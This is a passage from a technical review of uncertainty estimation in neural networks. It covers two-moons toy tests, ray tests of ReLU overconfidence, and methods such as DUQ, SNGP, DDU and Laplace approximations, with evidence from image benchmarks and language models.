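Far enough along a ray, DUQ's transformed features W_c f(x) move in a straight line because the network uses ReLUs. Unless they stop moving, their distance from the centroid grows in proportion to t, so K_c shrinks like e^(−kt²) for some positive k. The same growth that usually pushes a ReLU classifier's confidence toward 1 therefore pushes DUQ's certainty toward 0.

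How soon K_c falls depends on how fast the features move as the input moves away from the data. In the two-moons model, K_c falls to 0.5 at a distance of 1.12 from the centroid. If the transformed features start at the centroid and move by only 0.05 per unit of input distance, the input has to travel about 22 units before K_c reaches 0.5. The features along a ray can also pass close to a centroid again after the ray leaves the data, which would produce a blob of high confidence there.

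Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative because the penalty has no effect on sensitivity in directions perpendicular to the gradient. In the plane, certainty could change quickly in one direction and not at all in the perpendicular one. Barbu and Mou add that a smooth function can still be highly confident far from the data.

Other safeguards, including reversible networks, also produced good two-moons maps. A reversible network's inputs can be recovered from its features, so different inputs cannot collapse to exactly the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from reversible networks on higher-dimensional data. Good results on two moons are therefore weak evidence for choosing a safeguard for other datasets.

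The gradient penalty may be difficult to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports initially failing to train DUQ to a reasonable quality on two larger image datasets. It attributes the failure to the penalty and replaces it with spectral normalisation, although training still needed carefully chosen settings.

### Spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process

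SNGP, the method in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, directly limits how much the hidden layers can change the distance between two points. A residual layer computes x + g(x). If the outputs of g are always at most c times as far apart as its inputs, where c is below 1, then g can add or cancel at most c times the original distance. The layer's outputs are therefore between 1 − c and 1 + c times as far apart as its inputs.

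Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by shrinking a weight matrix whenever it would stretch some vector by more than a factor of c. ReLU never increases distances, so the limit on the matrix also limits g. Multiplying the guaranteed factors for the twelve layers gives the guaranteed factors for the whole stack.

| c | Smallest possible L₁ | Largest possible L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
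| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.95 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3,023 |

The paper recommends a value between 0.95 and 1 for ordinary dense layers. At 0.95, a twelve-layer network could map two inputs ten units apart to points only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ apart in feature space. Real networks probably preserve distances far better, since all twelve layers would have to cancel the same difference to reach this minimum. But the proof only rules out mapping different inputs to exactly the same point, so evidence that networks preserve distances well in practice has to come from experiments.

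SNGP places an approximate Gaussian process with kernel exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2) on top of these features. It uses many random cosine functions of the features, 1,024 in most of the paper's experiments, and a Laplace approximation for their weights. The variance of a logit is close to 1 when an input's features resemble none of the training features, and it falls as the number of similar training points grows.

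As in the last-layer Laplace approximation, training points do little to reduce the variance once the model is very confident about them. If 100 training points have the same features as an input, the input's variance is about 0.50 when the model's confidence on those points is 0.99, but rises to about 0.99 when the confidence is 0.9999, so most of the difference in variance between the moons and the empty plane is lost.

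### Which distance, and which uncertainty

The SNGP paper gives a decision-theoretic reason for low confidence away from the data. If nothing is known about the labels there, giving every class equal probability minimises the worst possible loss for a broad family of loss functions. The best overall prediction then mixes the model's probabilities with these equal ones, as CCU does.

From this, the paper argues that a classifier should be "distance aware", meaning that its uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. Its formal definition uses the average squared distance to the training points, which equals the squared distance from the data's mean plus a constant. On two moons, this average is therefore smallest at (0.5, 0.25), in the empty gap between the moons. Under this definition, a classifier should be at least as certain there as on the moons. But the maps that the paper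 treats as ideal follow distance to nearby data.

For two moons, the paper compared SNGP with

- a Gaussian process applied directly to the coordinates, as the reference
- an ensemble of ten networks
- Monte Carlo dropout with ten samples
- DNN-GP, which has SNGP's output layer but no spectral normalisation.

SNGP's uncertainty map resembled the reference, with low values on the moons and high values far from them. The ensemble and dropout had low uncertainty far from the decision boundary, even where there was no data. DNN-GP's uncertainty also depended strongly on the boundary, which suggests that its hidden layers had discarded information about distance. The paper found the same pattern on two flat Gaussian clusters.

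The main figure uses two different measures of uncertainty. The panels for the reference, DNN-GP and SNGP show the variance of the logit, while those for the ensemble and dropout show 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which depends only on the class probability. A second set of maps in the appendix uses the probability-based measure for every method, and there the decision boundary influences the maps of the distance-based methods more than in the main figure. SNGP and DNN-GP can be compared fairly in both sets, but the contrast with the ensemble in the main figure is partly due to the difference in measures.

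The variance can't lower confidence much by itself. It is at most about 1, and adjusting for a variance of 1 divides the logit gap by only 1.18. Low confidence far from the data therefore requires the average logit to return to nearly zero. It does so in an exact Gaussian process with this kernel, but a finite set of cosines keeps fluctuating. With 1,024 cosines and an output weight vector of norm 20, the logit far from the data is typically about 20/√1,024, or 0.6, which gives a confidence of about 0.65. More cosines would reduce the fluctuation.

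The SNGP paper also applies layer normalisation to the features before the Gaussian process in its image and language models. Because this removes the features' overall length, reports of two-moons tests of SNGP should state whether layer normalisation was used.

### Why the plane can hide collapse

SNGP's two-moons network first maps the two coordinates to 128 hidden units. With random weights, the coordinates map to two vectors that are nearly equal in length and nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.09 between them. The plane is therefore almost undistorted when it reaches the residual layers, which is a much more favorable starting point than most real inputs provide. The residual layers then add their corrections to it.

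The network's 128 units can easily hold both input coordinates along with whatever the classifier needs, so nothing has to be discarded. An image classifier usually has to compress thousands of pixel values into far fewer features, so many different images must get similar features. A good two-moons map doesn't show whether unfamiliar images will get features close to those of familiar ones.

Two moons can still reveal collapse caused by training or by the type of network. DNN-GP shows signs of it even with 128 units and residual connections. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows a more severe case and introduces Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), which also combines a spectrally normalised residual network with a Gaussian process. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the class prediction.

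On two moons, DUE's uncertainty was low on the training data and high both between the moons and away from them. An ordinary softmax network had low uncertainty everywhere except at the decision boundary. Replacing DUE's residual network with a plain fully connected one made its uncertainty low away from the data, even though the model still had a Gaussian process output. This replacement removes the residual connections and the spectral normalisation together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes, but SNGP's comparison with DNN-GP isolates the effect of the normalisation.

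A more demanding toy test would use a narrower network. If the last hidden layer had one unit, the features could not preserve both coordinates, and some pairs of distant points would have to share a feature value. A researcher could also compare distances between pairs of points before and after the hidden layers, which would show partial collapse more directly than a colour map does.

### A density fitted to the features

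*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* tests whether DUQ and SNGP need their special output layers. Its method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. It then fits a Gaussian to each class's training features by computing their mean and covariance in a single pass through the training data. The density of a new input's features under this mixture of Gaussians measures epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. DDU outperformed DUQ and SNGP on the paper's image tests.

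DDU measures feature density and softmax entropy separately because one model generally can't be the best at both modeling the features and predicting labels from them. Softmax entropy is also unreliable where the density is low. In a one-dimensional example, five networks trained on the same data all had high entropy where the classes overlapped, but their entropy ranged from low to high where there was no data.

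DUQ uses one score for both uncertainty from ambiguous inputs and uncertainty from missing data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* argues that an ambiguous input, which lies between two centroids, can be as far from both as an unfamiliar input is. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had argued that DUQ can represent ambiguity by placing the centroids close together, and they showed higher uncertainty where two Gaussian classes overlap. This shows that DUQ's score can reflect ambiguity, but not that a user can tell ambiguity apart from missing data. *probly* (2026), a paper on the software library of that name, accordingly treats DUQ's score as total uncertainty and does not split it into the two kinds.

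One Gaussian per class is a severe restriction on two moons. If the features preserved the shape of the crescents exactly, each Gaussian would also cover the hollow inside its moon. To prevent this, the hidden layers have to bend the plane so that points in the hollow are displaced from the training features in a direction in which those features barely vary. A slight bend may be enough, because a Gaussian with very little variance in a direction gives a low density to even a small displacement along it.

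Far from the data, the log density usually falls like −t², but the softmax confidence still tends to 1. A confidence map alone would therefore make the method look like a failure, as with DeepLR. The density needs its own map, with a threshold chosen from the densities of newly sampled points from the moons.

All these deep methods need only one network and one pass per prediction. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes them as attractive when speed is critical, but notes that they do not represent several competing explanations of the data, which an ensemble can do. It also cites Postels and colleagues (2022), who warn that the reliability of such estimates depends on the architecture and training choices.

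## Checking whether a two-moons result holds for deep networks

A deep network for images or text has far too many inputs for anyone to draw its full confidence map. A researcher can instead take a two-moons result through three tests that become steadily more realistic:

1. Repeat the ray test on the network's real input space, for example by multiplying images by a growing factor.
2. Repeat it with every input kept inside its valid range, such as pixel values from 0 to 1.
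3. Measure confidence on real data from other sources.

Most results for image networks date from 2018 to 2024 and concern small classifiers. In these networks, confidence rises far from the data, as it does on two moons. But whether a method removes this effect may be a poor guide to how well it handles unfamiliar photographs.

### Multiplying images by a growing factor

Hein and colleagues ran their scaling test on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The test finds the factor by which a noise image must be multiplied to raise a network's confidence in it to 99.9%. They drew 10,000 noise images with pixel values between 0 and 1 for each network, and compared plain training with ACET. The table also includes results after "projecting back", which means resetting every pixel value above 1 to 1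 after scaling.

| Dataset | Median factor, plain | Median factor, ACET | Projected images with over 95% confidence, plain | Projected images with over 95% confidence, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The plain networks became certain at modest factors, so the effect described by the theorem for ReLU networks occurs at reachable distances. On MNIST, ACET moved this effect so far out that it no longer matters in practice. On CIFAR-100 it did not move the median, even though the ACET network's mean confidence on ordinary noise images was only 1%, the lowest possible value with 100 classes. As with the sampling box on two moons, training had corrected the confidence only where the outside points were.

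Kristiadi and colleagues ran a similar test on Bayesian methods. For each dataset, they built a two-class task from the two classes that a network most often confused, and they multiplied noise images by 100. The plain networks had a mean confidence of at least 98.8% on this noise. With the last-layer Laplace approximation, which averages over plausible output weights, the mean fell to 67.5% on MNIST and to between 50.6% and 53.5% on the other three datasets. AUROC was between 0.936 and 0.998.

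The method also lowered confidence on familiar images. Mean confidence on test images fell from 99.9% to 79.4% for the MNIST pair and from 94.5% to 66.7% for the CIFAR-100 pair. The 79.4% figure is almost certainly too low, because networks of this kind usually tell two digits apart nearly perfectly.

With all classes included and the noise multiplied by 2,000, the results were less uniform. The all-layer version in this table simplifies the covariance matrix of the weights with a Kronecker factorisation.

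| Trained on | Confidence on noise, plain | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace | AUROC, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% | 0.096 |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% | 0.999 |

An AUROC of 0.096 on MNIST is much worse than guessing, although Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all the Bayesian methods perform well on far-away inputs. This result does not contradict their theorem, which covers two classes and guarantees only that the limit of the confidence, as inputs move away from the data, is below 1.

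The prior variance is a likely cause. Kristiadi and colleagues chose it partly to get low confidence on noise images of ordinary brightness. If the MNIST network was already fairly uncertain about those, a small variance would have been enough, and a small variance leaves the limit high. Consistent with this, the Laplace approximation lowered confidence on test images by only 0.8 points on MNIST but by 4.3 on CIFAR-10. The all-layer version avoided the failure but took 151 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 for the last-layer version.

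Both versions had produced good maps on the toy clusters. The MNIST result shows that a procedure can produce a good map of a small network and still fail on a larger one, even when its settings are chosen in the same way.

### Keeping the pixels valid

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not directly apply to images. The bounds on pixel values also limit how far an image can be from the training data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with each scaled to between 0 and 1, two images can be at most √3,072, or about 55, units apart. That is only about two and a half times the typical distance between two random noise images, which is about 23 units. On two moons, by contrast, the point (10, 10) is about twelve units from arcs with a radius of 1.

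A valid image can still receive very high confidence for no good reason. When Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled noise to the valid range, the plain networks were more than 95% confident in nearly all of it. These images look odd, because multiplying uniform noise by 8.1, the median factor for CIFAR-10, and then clipping it puts about 88% of the pixel values at the maximum. A factor of 49.8, the median for the ACET network on SVHN, puts 98% there, so that network was highly confident in about half of a set of almost blank white images.

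The experiment doesn't show how common such images are, because the search picked each factor to make the network confident. On smoothed noise images not selected this way, the plain networks had a mean confidence of 46% for MNIST, 61% for CIFAR-100, 72% for SVHN and 83% for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, this was low enough to separate noise from digits almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998.

When Hein and colleagues searched for high-confidence inputs by changing each pixel of the smoothed noise by up to 0.3, the mean confidence of all four plain networks rose to 100%. With ACET, it stayed between 1% and 16%. The plain networks therefore have high-confidence inputs close to almost every noise image, yet a researcher who only samples noise at random may never find one. A grid of 10,000 points would reveal most such regions in the plane, but no grid is fine enough for thousands of coordinates, so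 the test has to include a search.

### Unfamiliar photographs

A plain network is usually less confident on real images from other datasets than on its own test images. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and between 74% and 80% on house numbers, classrooms, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet. The AUROC for separating the test images from each of these sets by confidence was between 0.85 and 0.87. However, a plain network is usually more confident on scaled noise than on its test images.

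Confidence was lower on average for unfamiliar images, but a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted between 67% and 78% of the unfamiliar ones.

ACET greatly improved some of these comparisons and did not improve others. On house numbers, it cut the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 80% to 26% and raised the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.981. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the mean confidence was 76.4% with and without ACET, and the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.856 to 0.852. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images resemble the training images in structure.

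The last-layer Laplace approximation changed the ranking of realistic inputs even less, though it almost completely corrected the ranking of far-away ones. For a CIFAR-10 network, Kristiadi and colleagues report that it raised the AUROC from 0.109 to 1.000 on noise multiplied by 2,000, but only from 0.958 to 0.964 on house numbers and from 0.919 to 0.927 on classrooms.

Rashid and colleagues give the clearest comparison because they test the same methods on both far-away and realistic inputs. Their two far-away tests use noise images multiplied by 10,000 and noise images moved 10,000 units in a random direction. Even the move changes a typical CIFAR-10 pixel value by about 180, although valid values span a range of only 1. The realistic test averages results over house numbers, CIFAR-100 photographs, classrooms, pictures of clothing and two sets of ordinary noise images. For CIFAR-10, the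 table gives the FPR-95, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted by a threshold that accepts 95% of normal ones.

| Method | Trains on outside images | Scaled noise | Noise moved in a random direction | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | no | 100.0% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
| DDU | no | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| "None of these" class | yes | 20.0% | 40.0% | 5.7% |
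| PreLoad | yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |

DDU, which measures the density of a network's features, rejects every far-away input but is second worst on the realistic test. On MNIST, it accepted 47.7% of the realistic inputs, compared with 10.9% for the plain network. Choosing a method by its far-away score alone could therefore give a worse detector than the plain network. Outlier Exposure accepts every far-away input, but its error on realistic data is less than a third of DDU's.

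PreLoad and the "none of these" class work in much the same way, apart from PreLoad's squared features. They perform equally well on realistic CIFAR-10 data, within the error bars, so the squared features fix the behaviour far from the training data without noticeably affecting performance on realistic data. The training images probably account for most of that performance.

DDU is at a disadvantage in this comparison because PreLoad, Outlier Exposure and the "none of these" class were all trained with 300,000 outside images, while DDU used none. Rashid and colleagues also describe their DDU as a density model fitted to the standard network, and they seem to have left out the spectral normalisation that the original method uses to counter feature collapse. The realistic scores therefore reflect access to outside images as well as the methods.

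Later work treats the realistic problem as unsolved. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) defines overconfidence as a problem for any input outside the training distribution, however near, and looks for better outside samples to train on. It lists the usual sources of such samples as noise, corrupted inputs, mixtures of classes and unrelated datasets. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) estimate confidence from an image's distance to the training images in embedding space (a network's internal features), without retraining the network. They test this on several architectures and large image benchmarks. Distance from the training data is still useful there, but it is measured between features, so feature collapse matters as much as it did for DUQ and SNGP.

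### Why low-dimensional intuition can mislead

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs on image benchmarks with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99. The AUROC would be 0.5 if, as many papers claim, softmax confidence couldn't detect them. Methods designed to do better typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Pearce and colleagues conclude that plots of networks with two-dimensional inputs are misleading, for two reasons.

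First, a two-moons network takes only two coordinates as input, so it has no features to extract, and its last hidden layer is a simple transformation of the plane. An image network has to extract the strokes, edges or textures that distinguish its classes, and it learns to discard everything else. An unfamiliar image rarely contains those patterns in the usual strength and combination, so the features the network computes from it tend to be small or unusually mixed.

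Such features lower the confidence. If z is the vector of features and wᵢ the output weights for class i, the logit is

‖wᵢ‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between the two vectors. Pearce and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the weight vectors of the K classes have equal length and point as far away from each other as possible, which they found to be roughly true of trained networks. They also assume that z is equally badly aligned with every class except the best one. The confidence is then

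1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖z‖ · (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))),

where θ is the angle to the best class. The table evaluates this for ten classes.

| Length of the features | cos θ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 |

Halving both the length and the cosine reduces the confidence from 0.9999 to 0.70. The last row represents a ray far from the data, where the features become so long that the poor alignment no longer matters. The same formula therefore accounts for both the moderate confidence on unfamiliar photographs and the near-certainty on scaled noise.

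The arrangement of the output weights also matters. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three MNIST digits, with its output weights either frozen in various positions or free to train, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data. Test accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but the AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or free to train. As is often the case on two moons, accuracy did not predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

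Pearce and colleagues' second reason concerns the choice of outliers. In the plane, the most obvious way to make an outlier is to scale up a training point's coordinates, which makes a ReLU network's features grow too. They doubt that a digit with scaled-up pixel intensity should count as unfamiliar. Images, text and audio have bounded input ranges, and software can easily check whether a value lies outside them.

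### A hundred million random images

To test the idea that a network filters its inputs, Pearce and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels and made every pixel black or white. They trained a convolutional network on these digits, drew 2²⁷ (about 134 million) of the 2⁸¹ possible images at random, and looked at the ones with the highest confidence in each class. These images were noisy, but all had features resembling the right digit. In a separate experiment, deeper networks filtered more strongly.

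This is good evidence that the network's most confident predictions on random inputs are not arbitrary. In the two-moons plane, a classifier is most confident at the farthest points in the directions where the logit gap rises fastest, and these points need not resemble a moon.

The design also excludes the failure that the theorem describes, because a pixel that can only be black or white cannot be magnified, so the test contains no rays. The 134 million images tested are fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of the possible images. A random sample of that size does not show what a deliberate search would find, and Hein and colleagues found highly confident inputs near noise by searching.

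### How much extrapolation costs

Pearce and colleagues also examined why softmax confidence falls short of a perfect AUROC. They trained a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. They then scored the same network in several ways. When one score achieved a higher AUROC than another, they attributed the gain to the problem that the better score avoids.

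- Dividing the logits by 10 before the softmax avoids ties caused by rounding.
- Replacing the softmax score with a density fitted to the features avoids two further problems. One is extrapolation, where unfamiliar features get higher confidence than familiar ones. The other is overlap between the training classes, which gives some familiar images low confidence.
- Whatever the density score still misses counts as feature overlap, meaning feature collapse between familiar and unfamiliar images.

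Rounding cost nothing in this experiment. The table gives the other losses in points of AUROC, out of 100.

| Trained on | Extrapolation and class overlap | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for feature overlap on CIFAR-10, but its density score of 89.3 leaves 10.7, and the mean of 7.4 requires that figure too.)

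Pearce and colleagues say that this goes against common intuition in the field, because the effect familiar from two-dimensional plots accounts for the smaller part of the loss. That is true on average, but among the individual datasets it is true only of the colour photographs. On the two sets of simple grey images, extrapolation and class overlap together account for about six times as much of the loss as feature overlap. The 4.2 points are also an upper estimate for extrapolation alone, since they include the loss from overlapping classes.

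The 7.4-point figure depends on the quality of the density model, because any errors caused by a poor fit to the features count as feature overlap. Pearce and colleagues tuned the model carefully, but the true share of feature overlap could still be lower.

Pre-training removed nearly all of the loss. An EfficientNet pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned reached a mean AUROC of 99.5 with softmax entropy and 100.0 with the density score. The five datasets in this test were satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean leaves, which differ so obviously that telling them apart was probably easier than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

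As discussed under SNGP, a good two-moons map can't show how common this problem is in image networks. If feature overlap is the main problem for photographs, the standard two-moons picture tests a less important one.

### Predictions that drift toward a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports the broader finding that a deep network's predictions tend to move toward the best constant answer as inputs become less like the training data. The best constant answer is the one that minimises the training loss for a model that ignores its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data. On two moons it would be 0.5 for each class, which is what Hein and colleagues ask for.

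Kang and colleagues tested this on seven image datasets and one of Amazon reviews, using convolutional networks and a small language model. To measure unfamiliarity in both images and text, they trained a simple model to tell training inputs from test inputs. Its score is 0.5 if it cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. As this score rose, the network's predictions moved closer, on average, to the constant answer.

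Their explanation resembles the filtering account. In the later layers, the weight matrices mostly filter out the features of unfamiliar inputs, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. This leaves mainly the contribution of the biases, which in trained networks is close to the best constant answer. Kang and colleagues measured the shrinking signal directly on rotated digits and noisy photographs.

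A classifier could also give equal probabilities on unfamiliar inputs if its outputs simply shrank toward zero. Regression experiments count against this explanation. When Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a mean and a variance, the predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, as the best constant answer requires.

These findings are compatible with the theorem. Kang and colleagues analyze ReLU networks without biases and inputs of length at most 1. Multiplying an input to such a network by 10,000 multiplies every logit by 10,000, so a rotated or blurred image can give small logits at ordinary brightness and much larger ones when scaled up. The MNIST network of Kristiadi and colleagues shows both behaviors. Its mean confidence was 99% on digits, 66% on pictures of clothing and 100% on noise multiplied by 2,000.

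The drift toward a constant has known exceptions. It does not occur for adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the network, and Kang and colleagues say that they cannot yet predict exactly when it will occur. The constant prediction may also be a confident one. If 90% of the training examples belong to one class, a classifier that reverts to the class proportions will be 90% confident in that class.

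Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the loss so that the best constant answer is safe. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that reverts to the best constant answer abstains. On two moons, the average would be −1.5, so abstaining would again be best. However, a small ReLU network in the plane would probably not revert to the constant answer, because its features grow with distance from the training data instead of shrinking.

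### Inputs without a natural range

The strongest reason to keep the ray test is that many inputs have no natural upper limit. A patient's record, a sensor reading or the date in Hoffmann and Klein's model of Alzheimer's disease can fall far outside the training data and still be valid. A range check would flag such an input, but it can't distinguish valid extreme values from faulty ones. Kristiadi and colleagues defend their scaled noise for this reason, as a test for unbounded problems rather than for images.

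More recent work on low-dimensional data supports them. Grefsrud and colleagues suggest that the extreme probabilities they found far from their two-dimensional data may result from using ReLU networks and have little to do with what the data implies. They recommend anomaly detection or density estimation for warning about unfamiliar inputs, even though all the methods they tested were fairly well calibrated near the training data.

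Bounded inputs don't guarantee that softmax confidence will be reliable for images. Pearce and colleagues state that their results do not cover calibration or adversarial inputs, and that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data than on the unrelated datasets they used. Their ResNet-18 test had an average AUROC of 0.88, which means that an unfamiliar image gets higher confidence than a familiar one in about one in eight comparisons. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but probably not for a medical system that relies on low confidence to call in a doctor.

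The two sides mostly disagree about which inputs matter. The two-moons ray test is directly relevant when the inputs are unbounded measurements. For photographs, it reveals a real property of the network, but tests on unfamiliar images and searches within the valid range of pixel values are much better guides to how the network will behave in use.

### Models that read the dataset as context

Some newer models take the labelled two-moons points as part of their input and predict the class of a new point in a single pass, without training on the dataset. Their behaviour far from the data therefore comes from earlier training on other tasks.

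TabPFN is a transformer of this kind for tables of data. It was trained on a very large number of synthetic datasets to approximate the Bayesian prediction given the labelled examples. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* tests it on two moons and finds that its predictions far from the points return to maximum entropy, or a probability of 0.5 for each class. Plain ReLU networks fail to do this, and TabPFN does it without any outside points or special output layer. However, the maps end a few units from the arcs, so they don't show what happens at (10, 10).

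The paper's main aim is to split this uncertainty into its aleatoric and epistemic parts. It feeds TabPFN the labelled points one at a time and records the change Δₖ in the predicted probability at the test location after the k-th point. The variance that represents epistemic uncertainty is then roughly

(1/n²) · Σ k²Δₖ²,

where n is the number of labelled points. If the prediction still changes a lot after many points, the epistemic part is large. The rest of the entropy counts as aleatoric.

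Far from the moons, the method assigns nearly all of the uncertainty to the aleatoric part. This is probably because the prediction there starts near 0.5 and stays near 0.5 as the points arrive, so every Δₖ is close to zero, and so is the variance. By the usual definitions, the uncertainty there should be mostly epistemic, since a few labelled points at that location would probably change the prediction considerably. The paper also lists high epistemic uncertainty far from the data as a property that a good split should have.

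Results were better in gaps inside the data. In seven one-dimensional problems, the training points lay between −8 and −2 and between 2 and 8. The epistemic uncertainty bands widened visibly in the gap in six problems and only slightly in the seventh. The paper also suggests that the low values outside the data could be useful, because a search for better molecules guided by epistemic uncertainty would be less likely to propose extreme candidates that might be unstable or toxic.

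Splitting TabPFN's total uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts depends on conditions that the paper did not verify for TabPFN, including an assumed rate at which the predictions converge. The total doesn't depend on these assumptions because it comes directly from TabPFN's output. The total is the relevant measure for a two-moons test of confidence, and a map of the epistemic part alone would make TabPFN look overconfident where it is not.

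Researchers can run the same test on general language models by writing the points as text. Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, put 30 two-moons points with σ = 0.1 into a prompt and asked Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters to classify further points. To make the queries unfamiliar, Chung and colleagues started just above the top of the upper moon and just below the bottom of the lower one and moved the query points away in steps of 0.2 units, up to 2.2 units in total, which amounts to a short ray test in two directions.

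The paper gives conflicting accounts of the outcome. In the main text, the larger models' epistemic uncertainty rises as the queries move away, while their aleatoric uncertainty stays mostly fixed. In the appendix, aleatoric uncertainty rises and epistemic uncertainty is stable, which would match the result for TabPFN. Both accounts imply that the larger models' total uncertainty increases with distance, at least over these 2.2 units. In the smaller models, both kinds of uncertainty changed. Chung and colleagues suggest that the two can be told apart only in models large enough to learn reliably from their prompts.

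### What "far away" can mean for text

The theorem for ReLU networks does not carry over directly to language models. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model turns each token into a fixed vector. A user can replace or add tokens, but can't multiply a token's vector by 10,000. Language models are also not piecewise linear, because they use layer normalisation and attention.

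A prompt can still describe points along a ray, such as (10, 10) and (1000, 1000), because the numbers in it can grow without limit even though the token vectors do not. The two-moons test therefore carries over almost unchanged to tasks with numbers in the prompt, and a researcher could extend the queries of Chung and colleagues well beyond 2.2 units.

With ordinary language, researchers have to decide what counts as distance from the training data. When Chung and colleagues moved from two moons to multiple-choice questions about word meanings, they rephrased each question and inserted increasing numbers of stray characters, such as "@" and "!", while keeping its meaning. This tests whether a model handles unusual wording. A clearly written question about an unfamiliar subject would have a distance of zero on this scale, even though its content is far from the training data.

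The models' uncertainty, measured by total entropy, was barely correlated with the amount of distortion. The rank correlation was 0.21 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.08 for LLaMA2-70B and −0.04 for Mistral-7B. This could be the right behaviour, since a capable model can still read the distorted question and the correct answer has not changed. Adding stray characters to a question removes very little evidence about its answer, whereas moving a two-moons point to (10, 10) removes all nearby evidence about its label.

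The measure that Kang and colleagues used is more general because a simple model can learn to tell two collections of text apart without any notion of distance in the input. But it describes a whole collection, not a single prompt, and it can't exceed 1. Once the simple model separates the collections perfectly, text slightly outside the training data gets the same score as text that has nothing in common with that data. Distance between internal features applies to single prompts and has no such limit, but its usefulness depends on the features, which may place an unfamiliar question right next to a familiar one.
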